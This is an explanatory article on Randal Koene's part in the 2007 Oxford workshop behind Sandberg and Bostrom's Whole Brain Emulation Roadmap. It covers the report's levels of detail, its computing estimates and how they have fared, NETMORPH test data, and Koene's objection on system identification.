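# Randal Koene and the Oxford workshop behind the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap (2007–2008)

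## What the documents show about the workshop and Koene's part in it

Whole brain emulation (WBE), informally called mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology: a software model that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), usually called the Roadmap, is a 130-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. It describes scanning a brain's structure in fine detail, building a software model from the scan and running the model on a suitable computer. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 and came out in October 2008, and people regularly mix up the two dates.

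Randal Koene attended the workshop. He is a computational neuroscientist who works on neural prostheses and on rebuilding the function of brain tissue in software. The biography that accompanies Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 interview with him lists a doctorate from McGill, an engineering degree from Delft and a research professorship at Boston University. Koene founded Carboncopies, a non-profit foundation that promotes whole brain emulation.

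### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computer science. In their usage, a simulation has only some of the original's properties and may get the right outward results by any means, while an emulation has all the relevant properties and gets its results through the same internal causes. For example, a quartz clock simulates a pendulum clock if it always shows the same time. A software model in which a virtual pendulum releases virtual gears, tick by tick, emulates the pendulum clock.

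*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* formally defines simulation and emulation in a footnote. A system has a state x(t), which changes with inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F = f when the states of the two systems are matched one to one. This extra condition rules out a model whose internal workings are unrelated to the first system's but whose G is chosen to reproduce its outputs.

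A copy of a brain can't be expected to do exactly what the original does. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that two copies with minutely different starting states drift apart, and no copy of a brain will start in exactly the right state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, the copy may behave differently from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way.

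A lot hangs on the word "relevant". Someone who writes an emulator for an old games console reproduces its processor and memory and ignores the voltages in its chips, because the games don't depend on them. Which features of a brain one could ignore in the same way is an open question, and much of the Roadmap is about it. Sandberg and Bostrom do not think that anyone needs to understand how the whole brain produces thought. A complete inventory of the parts, plus the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough in principle. (In practice, they add, researchers would need some understanding just to know which data to collect.)

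### The workshop and the making of the report

FHI held the workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007. The Oxford Martin School's event page, *Workshop*, lists the invited fields as computational neuroscience, brain-scanning technology, computing and neurobiology. In the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also include nanotechnology, which fits the guest list, and thank thirteen participants. Bruce McCormick and Kenneth Hayworth had built machines that slice brain tissue for imaging, John Fiala worked on reconstructing synapses from electron micrographs, and Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas were known for their writing on molecular nanotechnology. The other eight were Robin Hanson, Rebecca Roache, Nick Shackel, Toby Ord, Todd Huffman, Peter Passaro, Eugene Leitl and Koene, whose first name is spelled "Randall".

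The participants presented findings, discussed what would have to happen before WBE became feasible, and answered an informal poll on how much detail an emulation needs. The organisers kept economic and social consequences, theory of mind, personal identity and ethics off the programme, although the participants included an economist (Hanson) and several philosophers. The organisers thought these debates would go better once people understood the brain better, and they expected later workshops to cover them. In the report, however, Sandberg and Bostrom cite Hanson on the economics of copyable minds and discuss what might bring large investors into the field.

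The Roadmap began as a white paper circulated among the participants. Sandberg and Bostrom then added material that the participants suggested before, during and after the meeting. They present the result as a first draft for others to correct. They also adopt Nick Szabo's standard of "falsifiable design", which says that anyone who proposes a technology that nobody can yet build should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

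In *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), a notice dated 29 October, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom chaired, describes the report as just published. Oxford's repository record for the report, *Whole brain emulation* (2008), gives the date as 1 January 2008. That must be a placeholder, because Sandberg and Bostrom mention a supercomputer result from 25 May 2008 and a ranking from June, so they were still writing a year after the workshop.

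### Where Koene appears in the Roadmap

Koene's name appears on three of the Roadmap's 130 pages. He is among the people thanked on page 6. His name also appears on page 82, in a citation for NETMORPH, a program for growing artificial nerve cells, and on page 120, in the matching entry, his only one in the reference list.

Some other participants' contributions are easier to identify. Fiala introduced the scale of levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom use to organise their estimates, and they credit him with it. A footnote on page 46 credits Hayworth with the text on one of the electron-microscope methods, and Freitas is credited with separate points on pages 27, 34 and 51. Sandberg and Bostrom dedicate the report to the memory of McCormick, who died in 2007, and describe his microscope over several pages. They thank Huffman, Passaro, Shackel and Roache but do not credit them with anything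 specific. Judged crudely by these credits, Koene is somewhere in the middle.

The measure is crude because Sandberg and Bostrom did not label most of the additions. Koene may have supplied or corrected any number of uncredited passages. If a copy of the original white paper were available, one could compare it with the report to see what the participants added, but not who added what.

### NETMORPH and artificial test data

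The one contribution that carries Koene's name addresses the problem of checking whether software has traced a brain's wiring correctly. In the method that Sandberg and Bostrom favour, technicians would cut the brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and have software trace every nerve fibre from slice to slice to recover the wiring. Nobody knows the correct wiring of real tissue in advance. People can trace the fibres by hand, but this takes one or two hours per cubic micrometre, or one to two million hours for a cube a tenth of a millimetre on a side.

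The alternative is to make artificial tissue whose wiring is known because a program laid it down. The technical term for such a known answer is ground truth, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the artificial data "phantom datasets". NETMORPH is their example of a program that could supply them. Going by the descriptions in *Independently Outgrowing Neurons and Geometry-Based Synapse Formation* and in *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools*, it works like this:

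1. The user writes text files that specify the population of neurons, the shape typical of each kind, and the conditions under which synapses form.
2. The program places the neurons in three-dimensional space. Each has an axon, which carries signals away from the cell, and dendrites, which receive them. At the tip of every growing branch sits a growth cone.
3. At each time step, each growth cone has some probability of lengthening its branch, some probability of splitting into two daughter cones, and some probability of turning. Repeated over many steps, these random choices produce a branching tree.
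4. The neurons grow independently of one another. Where a stretch of axon crosses a stretch of dendrite and comes close enough, the program puts a synapse.

The probabilities come from measurements of real neurons. The program models only the statistics of growth, not its chemistry. *A Morpho-Density Approach to Estimating Neural Connectivity*, a later paper, used NETMORPH to grow 100,000 neurons of one type from the rat cortex, each over 18 simulated days. It describes the match between the simulated neurons and real ones as very close, with the caution that the growth settings are based on a limited sample of real cells.

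Sandberg and Bostrom describe the next stage in a single sentence, proposing to use the network to make "virtual slices". In outline, one passes a series of parallel planes through the finished model and works out which branches each plane cuts and the shape of each cross-section. Drawing these cross-sections produces a stack of images like those from a microscope. The reconstruction software receives only these images and has to list which neuron connects to which.

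Researchers can then compare the two lists. The Roadmap does not specify a scoring rule, but the obvious one counts the connections that the software missed and those that it reported but that do not exist. Suppose the true network has 1,000 connections and the software reports 950, of which 900 are real. It has found 90% of the real connections, and about 5% of those it reported are false. With a program like NETMORPH, researchers can repeat the test on as many new networks as they like to learn whether a good score was luck.

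This is a sensible idea (Carboncopies' Brain Emulation Challenge later returned to artificial test data), but a good score would prove less than it seems to. Real slices stretch, tear and go missing, while virtual ones have such damage only if someone adds it. NETMORPH also puts synapses where branches come close together, so software that guesses a connection at every near-contact would score better on its virtual tissue than on a real brain. Sandberg and Bostrom note in another chapter that geometry is an unreliable guide to the strength of connections in real brains. And the test covers only wiring. It doesn't address what they call the hardest and least understood problem, working out from images how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. Koene himself later criticised the report for neglecting that problem.

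The NETMORPH program was also a joint product. *NETMORPH* (Koene, Tijms and colleagues, 2009) has eight authors, with Koene first, and the growth rules build on earlier work by one of them, Jaap van Pelt. According to the biography in Muehlhauser's interview, Koene led the project in collaboration with VU University Amsterdam, which the order of authors supports. The journal article came out almost a year after the Roadmap, so Sandberg and Bostrom could cite only the program's website.

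### "Core member" of a working group

The same biography calls Koene "a core member" of an Oxford working group that met in 2007 to create the first roadmap to WBE. Elsewhere the word is "principal" instead of "core". Two other biographies, *Randal A. Koene* on Carboncopies and *Randal Koene* on the podcast site Singularity Weblog, call him simply a "member".

The Roadmap refers to workshop participants, never to a working group. If "working group" means the people who came to Oxford and commented on the white paper, it is fair to call Koene a "member", along with the twelve others. Nothing in the Roadmap supports "core" or "principal", because it doesn't rank the participants, and the people it relies on most visibly are Fiala and Hayworth.

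The first ten names in the list of thanks are in alphabetical order, from Fiala to Shackel, but Koene, Freitas and Roache follow out of order. It looks as if someone added these three later. They may have joined late, sent comments from a distance, or just been forgotten at first. The order is weak evidence about their roles, and Freitas gets more credit in the text than most.

On the page for its project to update the Roadmap, Carboncopies describes the 2008 report as "a compilation of articles" by the workshop participants, with Sandberg and Bostrom as editors. This is wrong, or at least very imprecise. The title page lists Sandberg and Bostrom as authors, no chapter has a byline, and the whole report shares one reference list. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves describe a white paper with suggested additions. The closest thing to a contributed article is Hayworth's passage on the electron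 microscope, which is a few paragraphs long. The Carboncopies description would make each of the thirteen, including Koene, a co-author rather than a commentator.

### Who named it

The other large claim is that Koene invented the term "whole brain emulation". The biography accompanying Muehlhauser's interview says he proposed it in 2000. Singularity Weblog says he coined it on his website, MindUploading.org, but gives no year. The Carboncopies biography also links the term to that website, and credits him with the "specific approach" as well as the name. Koene's own account is more modest. On a personal page titled *hello, world!*, he writes that "our small group of early pioneers" introduced the field under that name around 2000.

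These accounts may be compatible, since one member of a small group may have thought of a phrase that the group then adopted. But they aren't independent. They all seem to go back to Koene or to people who worked with him, and none cites a dated document from the time.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" doesn't credit anyone with coining the term. Its appendix on the history of the idea begins with the scientist J. D. Bernal in 1929 and includes Arthur C. Clarke's fiction. Sandberg and Bostrom identify Merkle's 1989 technical report as the first careful analysis, followed by work from Hans Moravec, Hanson and Leitl. They don't mention Koene in the appendix, but they don't discuss who named the idea there either, so his absence isn't evidence that someone else did.

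Their reference list offers a faint clue. The works from the 1990s that name the technology in their titles use "uploads" or "uploading" (Hanson in 1994, Leitl in 1995 and Algimantas Malickas in 1996). "Brain emulations" first appears in a title in 2008, in another piece by Hanson. This pattern fits equally well whether the newer term came in around 2000 or around 2005, and whoever introduced it. An archived copy of MindUploading.org from 2000, or a dated message on a mailing list, could fix the year but might not show whether Koene or somebody else in the group used the term first.

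## The report's levels of emulation, the participants' poll and the computing estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom use two numbered scales in the Roadmap, which are easy to confuse because both are headed "Level". One scale describes how well an emulation works, and the other how finely it models the brain. A "level 5 emulation" could therefore mean a copy that behaves like one particular individual, or a model of the electrical currents in every stretch of nerve fibre.

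### The success criteria

The scale of success runs from 1a to 6c. The first levels are collections of data: an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete three-dimensional scan (1b) and a database that combines them (2). Sandberg and Bostrom do not count any of these as an emulation. A model meets criterion 3 if it produces activity of the right general kind, such as waking or slow-wave sleep, and criterion 4 if it shows the full range of behaviour and learning of its species. To meet criterion 5, its activity must be more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and it must have most of the original's memories and skills. Someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

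The last three criteria are that the emulation can fill a social role such as a job (6a), is conscious (6b) and is the same person as the original (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom list these for completeness but mostly set them aside, because they are poorly understood and hard to test.

### The levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the other scale from Fiala's. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the one before it. The last column gives their estimate of the computing needed to run a human brain in real time, in operations per second (FLOPS).

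| Level | Name | What the model tracks | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional regions and their links | no estimate |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
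| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10²² |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes sit | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |
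| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions | no estimate |

In a typical level 4 model, each neuron is a single point. It adds up the signals arriving at its synapses, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and resets. The model records which neuron connects to which, how each neuron tends to fire, and the state of each synapse, which changes with use. It leaves out the neuron's shape and the currents that produce the spike.

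Models of this kind can reproduce real firing surprisingly well with little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose own model needs 13 operations per simulated millisecond and can show 21 features of real firing. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the actual currents through a neuron's membrane, need 1,200 operations and show 19. Izhikevich's model has nothing that corresponds to those currents, so by the Roadmap's definitions it only simulates the neuron. It could still be a component of an emulated brain, as long as the other neurons respond only to the spikes.

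At level 5, the software divides each neuron into compartments, stretches of fibre short enough for a single voltage to describe each one. Each compartment works like a small electrical circuit, in which the membrane stores charge like a capacitor and the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) act as variable resistors. The program solves the equations for each compartment and passes current between neighbours. It needs compartments because signals can interact in the branches of a dendrite before they reach the cell body, which a model that treats each neuron as a single point can't reproduce. Because of these interactions, parts of one neuron may act as small networks.

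Level 6 adds chemistry, with about a hundred substances in each compartment. Hormones and similar chemicals can change the firing pattern of a whole network, and a level 6 model tracks the concentrations of these chemicals as well as their effects on the membrane. But concentrations may be too coarse in places. The tiny spines on which many synapses sit hold so few molecules of some kinds that chance matters, and chemical switches that are stable in larger volumes become unstable there. Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling the statistics of this noise may be enough, without tracking each molecule.

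Emulating a brain in finer detail takes more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. The mechanics of molecules is well known, but nobody can write down what a brain region computes. The first emulations may therefore have to be more detailed than later ones, since their builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

### Scale separation

A model at any of these levels leaves out all finer detail. This works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a summary of the small-scale events is enough to predict the large-scale ones accurately. Their example is a laser, whose light comes from atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field. Equations for the growth and decay of whole patterns of light, called modes, predict the laser's behaviour accurately without tracking individual atoms.

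Sandberg and Bostrom's counterexample is turbulence, in which eddies of all sizes affect one another, with no gap between large and small. They write that large-scale prediction is impossible without simulating the entire small scale. That is a little too strong, because engineers routinely approximate the small eddies. But these approximations predict average behaviour, such as the drag on a wing, rather than the course of one particular flow. Emulating a particular brain requires something closer to that second kind of prediction.

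If brains are like turbulent fluids, a level 5 model would leave out causes that matter. It might still produce brain-like activity, but not for the same reasons as the original brain, and a better scan at the same level wouldn't fix this. The model would need finer detail, perhaps down to single molecules. On the Roadmap's most optimistic trend, enough computing power for level 10 would be available in 2111. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that WBE is infeasible if no usable cut-off exists.

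The Roadmap suggests that a cut-off above the atomic level is likely to fall either at the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the detailed chemistry, or between modelling single molecules and modelling concentrations. It also cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. This result is a problem for models that average over groups of neurons, but not for level 4, which includes every neuron. The weaker standard of accuracy also supports a cut-off above the atomic level, since an emulation would only need to reproduce the statistics of small-scale events that amount to noise.

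A 2008 review on the philosophy-of-mind blog Conscious Entities compares the brain to a car, which depends on molecular interactions but can be simulated in terms of pistons and cylinders. After reading the Roadmap, the reviewer thought the level of detail an emulation needs is probably somewhere below the neuron, where kinds of neurotransmitter matter but individual molecules don't. To find this level, Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a small model at the finest resolution possible and removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes.

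### The participants' poll

No one had run such a test in 2007, so the workshop poll collected opinions. Sandberg and Bostrom report the results in a single paragraph, writing that the consensus "appeared to be level 4-6". Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

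Fiala is the only participant whose opinion is recorded by name, and Koene's vote is not on record. Fiala thought WBE needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and proteins contribute to its computations. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5.

The participants also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. This resolution suits the anatomy, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, but is less suitable for level 6 because an electron microscope at that resolution shows little about chemical concentrations.

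The poll is weak evidence about which level of detail brain emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the wording of the question, the number of people who answered or the votes for each level. The answers may not be comparable, because Fiala had individual brains in mind (success criterion 5), while someone thinking of criterion 3 could reasonably accept a coarser model. The dozen or so people who accepted an invitation to a workshop on WBE also did not represent neuroscience as a whole. The poll does explain why the Roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6.

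Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still describe the hardware requirements for brain emulation as "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs.

### The computing estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing for each level by multiplying the number of components, the operations per update and the updates per second. For level 5 the calculation is:

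- 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, or 10¹⁵ compartments;
- about 10³ operations per compartment, close to Izhikevich's figure for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations;
- 10⁴ time steps per second, because ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond.

The product is 10²² FLOPS. The Roadmap extends two price trends to estimate when that much computing power will be affordable. Computing power per dollar had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. On these trends, $1 million buys enough for level 5 in 2033 at the supercomputer rate or in 2068 at the ordinary rate. A budget of $1 billion buys a thousand times as much, which equals three tenfold increases, so it brings the dates forward by 11.1 or 19.1 years.

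| Level | $1 million, supercomputer trend | $1 million, ordinary computers | $1 billion, supercomputer trend | $1 billion, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's "rough conclusion" is that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. Their figures support this only on the faster trend or with roughly the billion-dollar budget.

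Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. At level 4, the Roadmap's factors are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 10³ steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸. At level 5, the thousand operations cover a whole millisecond, but the calculation counts them for every tenth of a millisecond, so the total should be 10²¹. (An appendix gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for nearly the same model, apparently by counting one millisecond as a second.) Sandberg and Bostrom call the estimates debatable and say that a factor of ten moves a date by only about five years.

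The supercomputer dates contain a larger error. They start from Roadrunner, which reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 and cost around $100 million, so they apply to a $100 million computer. Under the Roadmap's own formula for price and performance, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in about 2026 and 10²² FLOPS in about 2041.

Some estimates for the brain are much lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPS, ten million times less than the Roadmap's figure for level 5. Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to match a brain's competence in a brain-like way, which doesn't require reproducing the currents in a particular person's neurons.

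### How the hardware forecast has fared

The earlier of the two level 4 dates, 2019, has passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 delivered 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. At that price, $1 million of chips would perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a little under a tenth of the printed level 4 requirement and a hundredth of the corrected one. This is a peak rate, and the price excludes servers.

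The result depends heavily on numerical precision. NVIDIA rates its 2026 Vera Rubin rack at 288 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers but only 2.4 × 10¹⁵ with 64-bit ones, the precision that supercomputer rankings use. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports the price, an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley. For a conventional supercomputer, Zanichelli and colleagues give a typical cost of $600 million, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) ranking lists El Capitan, in California, at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Dividing performance by price gives:

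| What $1 million buys | Precision | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026, supercomputer trend | 64-bit | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AI chips, end of 2025 | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Share of a Vera Rubin rack | 16-bit | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Share of El Capitan, at $600 million | 64-bit | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Forecast for 2026, ordinary computers | mixed | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of a Vera Rubin rack | 32-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
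| Share of a Vera Rubin rack | 64-bit | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

(The forecasts are in 2007 dollars, which makes current hardware look worse, but by less than a factor of two.)

Prices have followed the slow trend at best at 64 bits, and lie between the two trends at 16 bits. It is uncertain whether 16 bits are enough for an emulation, since rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps a second. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic in their estimates, but 32-bit numbers for the model's stored state.

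The fastest machines have also fallen behind the optimistic trend, in which the record grows tenfold every 3.7 years. According to TOP500 (2026), the leader in June 2026 was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, so tenfold growth has taken about 5.4 years since Roadrunner. "Before mid-century" is still possible for a well-funded project. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, $1 billion of chips would reach 10²² 16-bit operations per second around 2038, and $1 million of chips would reach it around 2055.

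Memory has turned out to be a bigger obstacle than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. They thought processing power would be the more serious problem and that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes of working memory needed for level 4 by 2019. El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory in total. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and find that it has 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. They now regard memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains.

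Researchers have already used 14,000 graphics processors to run a network of much simplified neurons, roughly the size of the human brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a large AI cluster could simulate neurons with five compartments each. Their estimate leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation without any synaptic change to be a "severely confused mind".

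## Koene's views on the detail an emulation needs, and the experiments that bear on them

Koene's vote in the 2007 poll is not on record, but in 2014 Muehlhauser asked him much the same question, about how much detail an emulation would need to fill a human social role (success criterion 6a). Koene expected a mixture of levels of detail. He thought the timing and patterns of spikes would often be enough, because spikes carry sensory signals and drive muscles, and because their relative timing on the two sides of a synapse helps form long-term memories. In some places an emulation might need finer detail, for example to distinguish kinds of receptor at a synapse. He called this "strictly a hunch".

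He also distinguished the detail researchers must measure from the detail the finished emulation must simulate. For instance, they might have to examine a synapse's receptors closely to set a single number for its strength in a spiking model. Koene expected researchers to need a connectome that shows the small fibres and synapses, plus a great deal of electrical recording. He thought they were less likely to have to map every protein in a brain, though they would need to study proteins thoroughly in representative samples.

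Koene didn't name a level, but these answers suggest he is somewhere near levels 4 to 6, like most of the workshop's participants. He asked readers not to take his answer as "spiking neural networks", the Roadmap's name for level 4, because he regards that as a type of network model and not a standard for collecting data. His mixture is consistent with the Roadmap, where Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation might use different levels of detail in different parts of the system.

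In "Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation" (2012), part of a journal's special issue on mind uploading, Koene introduces a notation with three elements: the state of a mind, the transition functions that turn one state into the next, and the update functions that change the transition functions, as in learning. Measurements of the brain have to supply all three. Koene says the necessary resolution depends on the brain region and the task, and he stresses measurement in living brains. The companion paper, "Experimental Research in Whole Brain Emulation" (2012), repeats that last point in its subtitle, which calls for new ways of taking measurements in living brains.

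Koene has recently been a little more definite. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) call the cellular level "prima facie plausible", because scans show cells and synapses clearly and models already predict the spikes of single cells well. They want to settle the matter by testing whether an emulation matches the original in its firing statistics and its performance on a battery of cognitive tasks. An emulation of someone with dyslexia, for example, should have dyslexia too. They also mention evidence that could favour finer detail. A common variant of the COMT gene, which affects how the brain breaks down dopamine, is associated with better working memory, and a model without dopamine chemistry might lose such differences between people.

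### The Roadmap's assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind WBE on page 15 of the Roadmap, and Muehlhauser asked Koene about each.

| Assumption | Meaning | Koene's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything about the mind depends on the physical | Yes, if mental functions can run on different hardware |
| Computability | A computer can reproduce all brain activity that affects behaviour | Yes, at the precision that matters |
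| Non-organicism | Nobody needs to understand the brain as a whole | Yes |
| Scale separation | Some cut-off exists below which detail can be summarised | "Yes-ish" |
| Component tractability | People can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to simulate them | Yes, but signals matter more than parts |
| Simulation tractability | A practical computer can run the model | Yes |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, not the whole body | "Maybe, but not quite" |

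On computability, Koene compares an emulation with digital audio, which captures what listeners care about without copying the sound with infinite precision. He adds that the brain uses redundant groups of neurons and bursts of spikes to make its signals more reliable. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis had argued that consciousness is incomputable because it arises from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene replied that Nicolelis had no evidence that it matters whether the interacting parts are cells or components of an emulation.

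Koene's answer on component tractability is "It's the signals that matter!" He would draw a box around some piece of the brain, decide which signals going in and out are of interest, and find the function that connects them. A researcher wouldn't need to understand everything inside a neuron, just as someone studying an unknown chip would record high and low voltages and ignore the heat it gives off.

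It is hard to know which signals an emulation can ignore. Koene raised this problem before the Oxford workshop, in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* (Koene 2006). He asks whether one can replace neurons with anything that keeps the same inputs and outputs, and what to do about the effects of temperature, oxygen and other chemicals. A replacement that behaves perfectly in a laboratory recording could go wrong when it is exposed to a hormone that nobody counted as an input.

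Koene thought it odd to list brain-centredness at all. He said that where to draw the boundary of an emulation is a choice, and that how much of the body it needs has little bearing on whether WBE is feasible. That seems right for building an emulation, but the later dispute over a virtual fly showed that the body matters a good deal for testing one.

Muehlhauser also asked about the Roadmap's table of possible complications, in which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how likely an emulation is to need each one. Koene agreed with most of the entries, had no opinion on the spinal cord and did not comment on quantum computation. He qualified the entry on "dynamical state", the brain's activity at the moment of scanning. The table rates it "very unlikely" to be needed but a profound problem if it is, since most of the proposed methods scan dead tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people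 have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped.

Koene accepted that an emulation can probably do without this snapshot, but he thought researchers might still have to record the brain in action to learn how its parts respond. Recovery from a coma doesn't bear on whether they need those recordings, because the patient wakes with the same neurons and synapses, which still respond as they did before, while an emulation's builders have to find out what those responses are.

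### System identification

This is the basis of Koene's main objection to the Roadmap. He told Muehlhauser that it "did not constitute a 'roadmap'" because it lacked a concrete plan showing that WBE is possible and feasible. He said it concentrated on scanning structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means recording a component's inputs and outputs to find the function that turns one into the other. He added that everyone involved was "pretty much in agreement" about this, though his is the only account of that agreement.

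His model for system identification is the work of Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer whose group built a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. The mathematics behind it is the Volterra series, which describes a system whose output depends on its recent inputs and on how those inputs interact:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t−τ) + Σ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) + …

Here x(t) is 1 if a spike arrives at time step t and 0 if not, and y(t) is the output. The constant k₀ is the output with no input, and k₁(τ) is the effect of one spike τ steps later. The term k₂ is the effect of two spikes beyond the sum of their separate effects, with each pair counted once. Further terms cover triples and larger groups.

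An invented example shows how it works. Suppose the output is a voltage, and it stays at zero without input. A single spike produces 4 millivolts one step later, 2 millivolts two steps later, and then nothing. If spikes simply added up, two spikes in consecutive steps would give 4 + 2 = 6 millivolts just after the second. The experimenter measures 9, so the pair adds 3. The fitted model is:

y(t) = 4x(t−1) + 2x(t−2) + 3x(t−1)x(t−2)

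For three spikes in a row, a pattern the experimenter hasn't tried, the model predicts 4, 9, 9 and 2 millivolts in the four steps after the first spike. If the component fires above 8 millivolts, it should fire twice. A model without the pair term would predict at most 6 millivolts and no firing. But if the experimenter then tries three spikes and measures 12 millivolts in the third step instead of 9, the model lacks a term for triples, which no amount of data on single spikes and pairs would have revealed.

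The number of terms also grows quickly. With 16 inputs and a memory of 50 time steps, there are 800 possible single-spike terms and 319,600 pairs. Berger's group therefore uses methods that set most terms to zero. According to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, these methods cut the number of free parameters by a factor of ten without losing accuracy.

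### How far the objection holds

Some of Koene's criticism is fair. Sandberg and Bostrom restrict their chapter on interpreting scans to image-based methods and set aside the alternative of recording activity from inside the brain. They don't explain how to measure the input and output of every component, or how to divide a brain into pieces small enough to attempt this.

The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap acknowledges the gap, however, and calls itself a "first draft". One of its milestones is to show that all the relevant functional properties at some level can be deduced from scan data, and it lists how much of this is possible among its main uncertainties. It proposes testing this by scanning a system whose function is already known and checking whether the interpretation of the scan is correct. It also describes something close to system identification for single cells, in which software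 adjusts a model neuron until it responds to injected currents as the real one did.

Koene also exaggerated when he said the roadmap was "almost exclusively" about acquiring structural data. The chapters on scanning and image interpretation take up 24 of its 130 pages, and simulation and computing take up more.

The Roadmap contains some of the best evidence for Koene's view. Sandberg and Bostrom report that "silent" synapses, which lack one type of working receptor, look the same as active ones under an electron microscope, so a perfect picture of the wiring would include connections that do nothing. They suggest staining for the missing receptor, which would identify silent synapses without any recording from living tissue.

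The Roadmap also cites experiments in which different combinations of ion channels produced the same neural activity, so recording a neuron's activity may not reveal which channels produced it. This needn't worry Koene as long as the input–output function stays the same, but two such neurons could respond differently to a drug or a change in temperature. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and they recommend stimulating or silencing neurons.

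By 2025 Koene's views had come close to the Roadmap's plan. Linssen and Koene call high-resolution microscopy followed by reconstruction the "most foreseeable path" to WBE, and say that functional properties might be inferred from known links between structure and function or from extra chemical scans.

### The hippocampal prosthesis

In the hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The prosthesis records spikes in CA3, predicts what CA1 should do, and delivers the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses. The model described in *Memory Prosthesis* turns incoming spikes into a voltage, adds random noise and the after-effects of the cell's own firing, and produces a spike when the total crosses a threshold.

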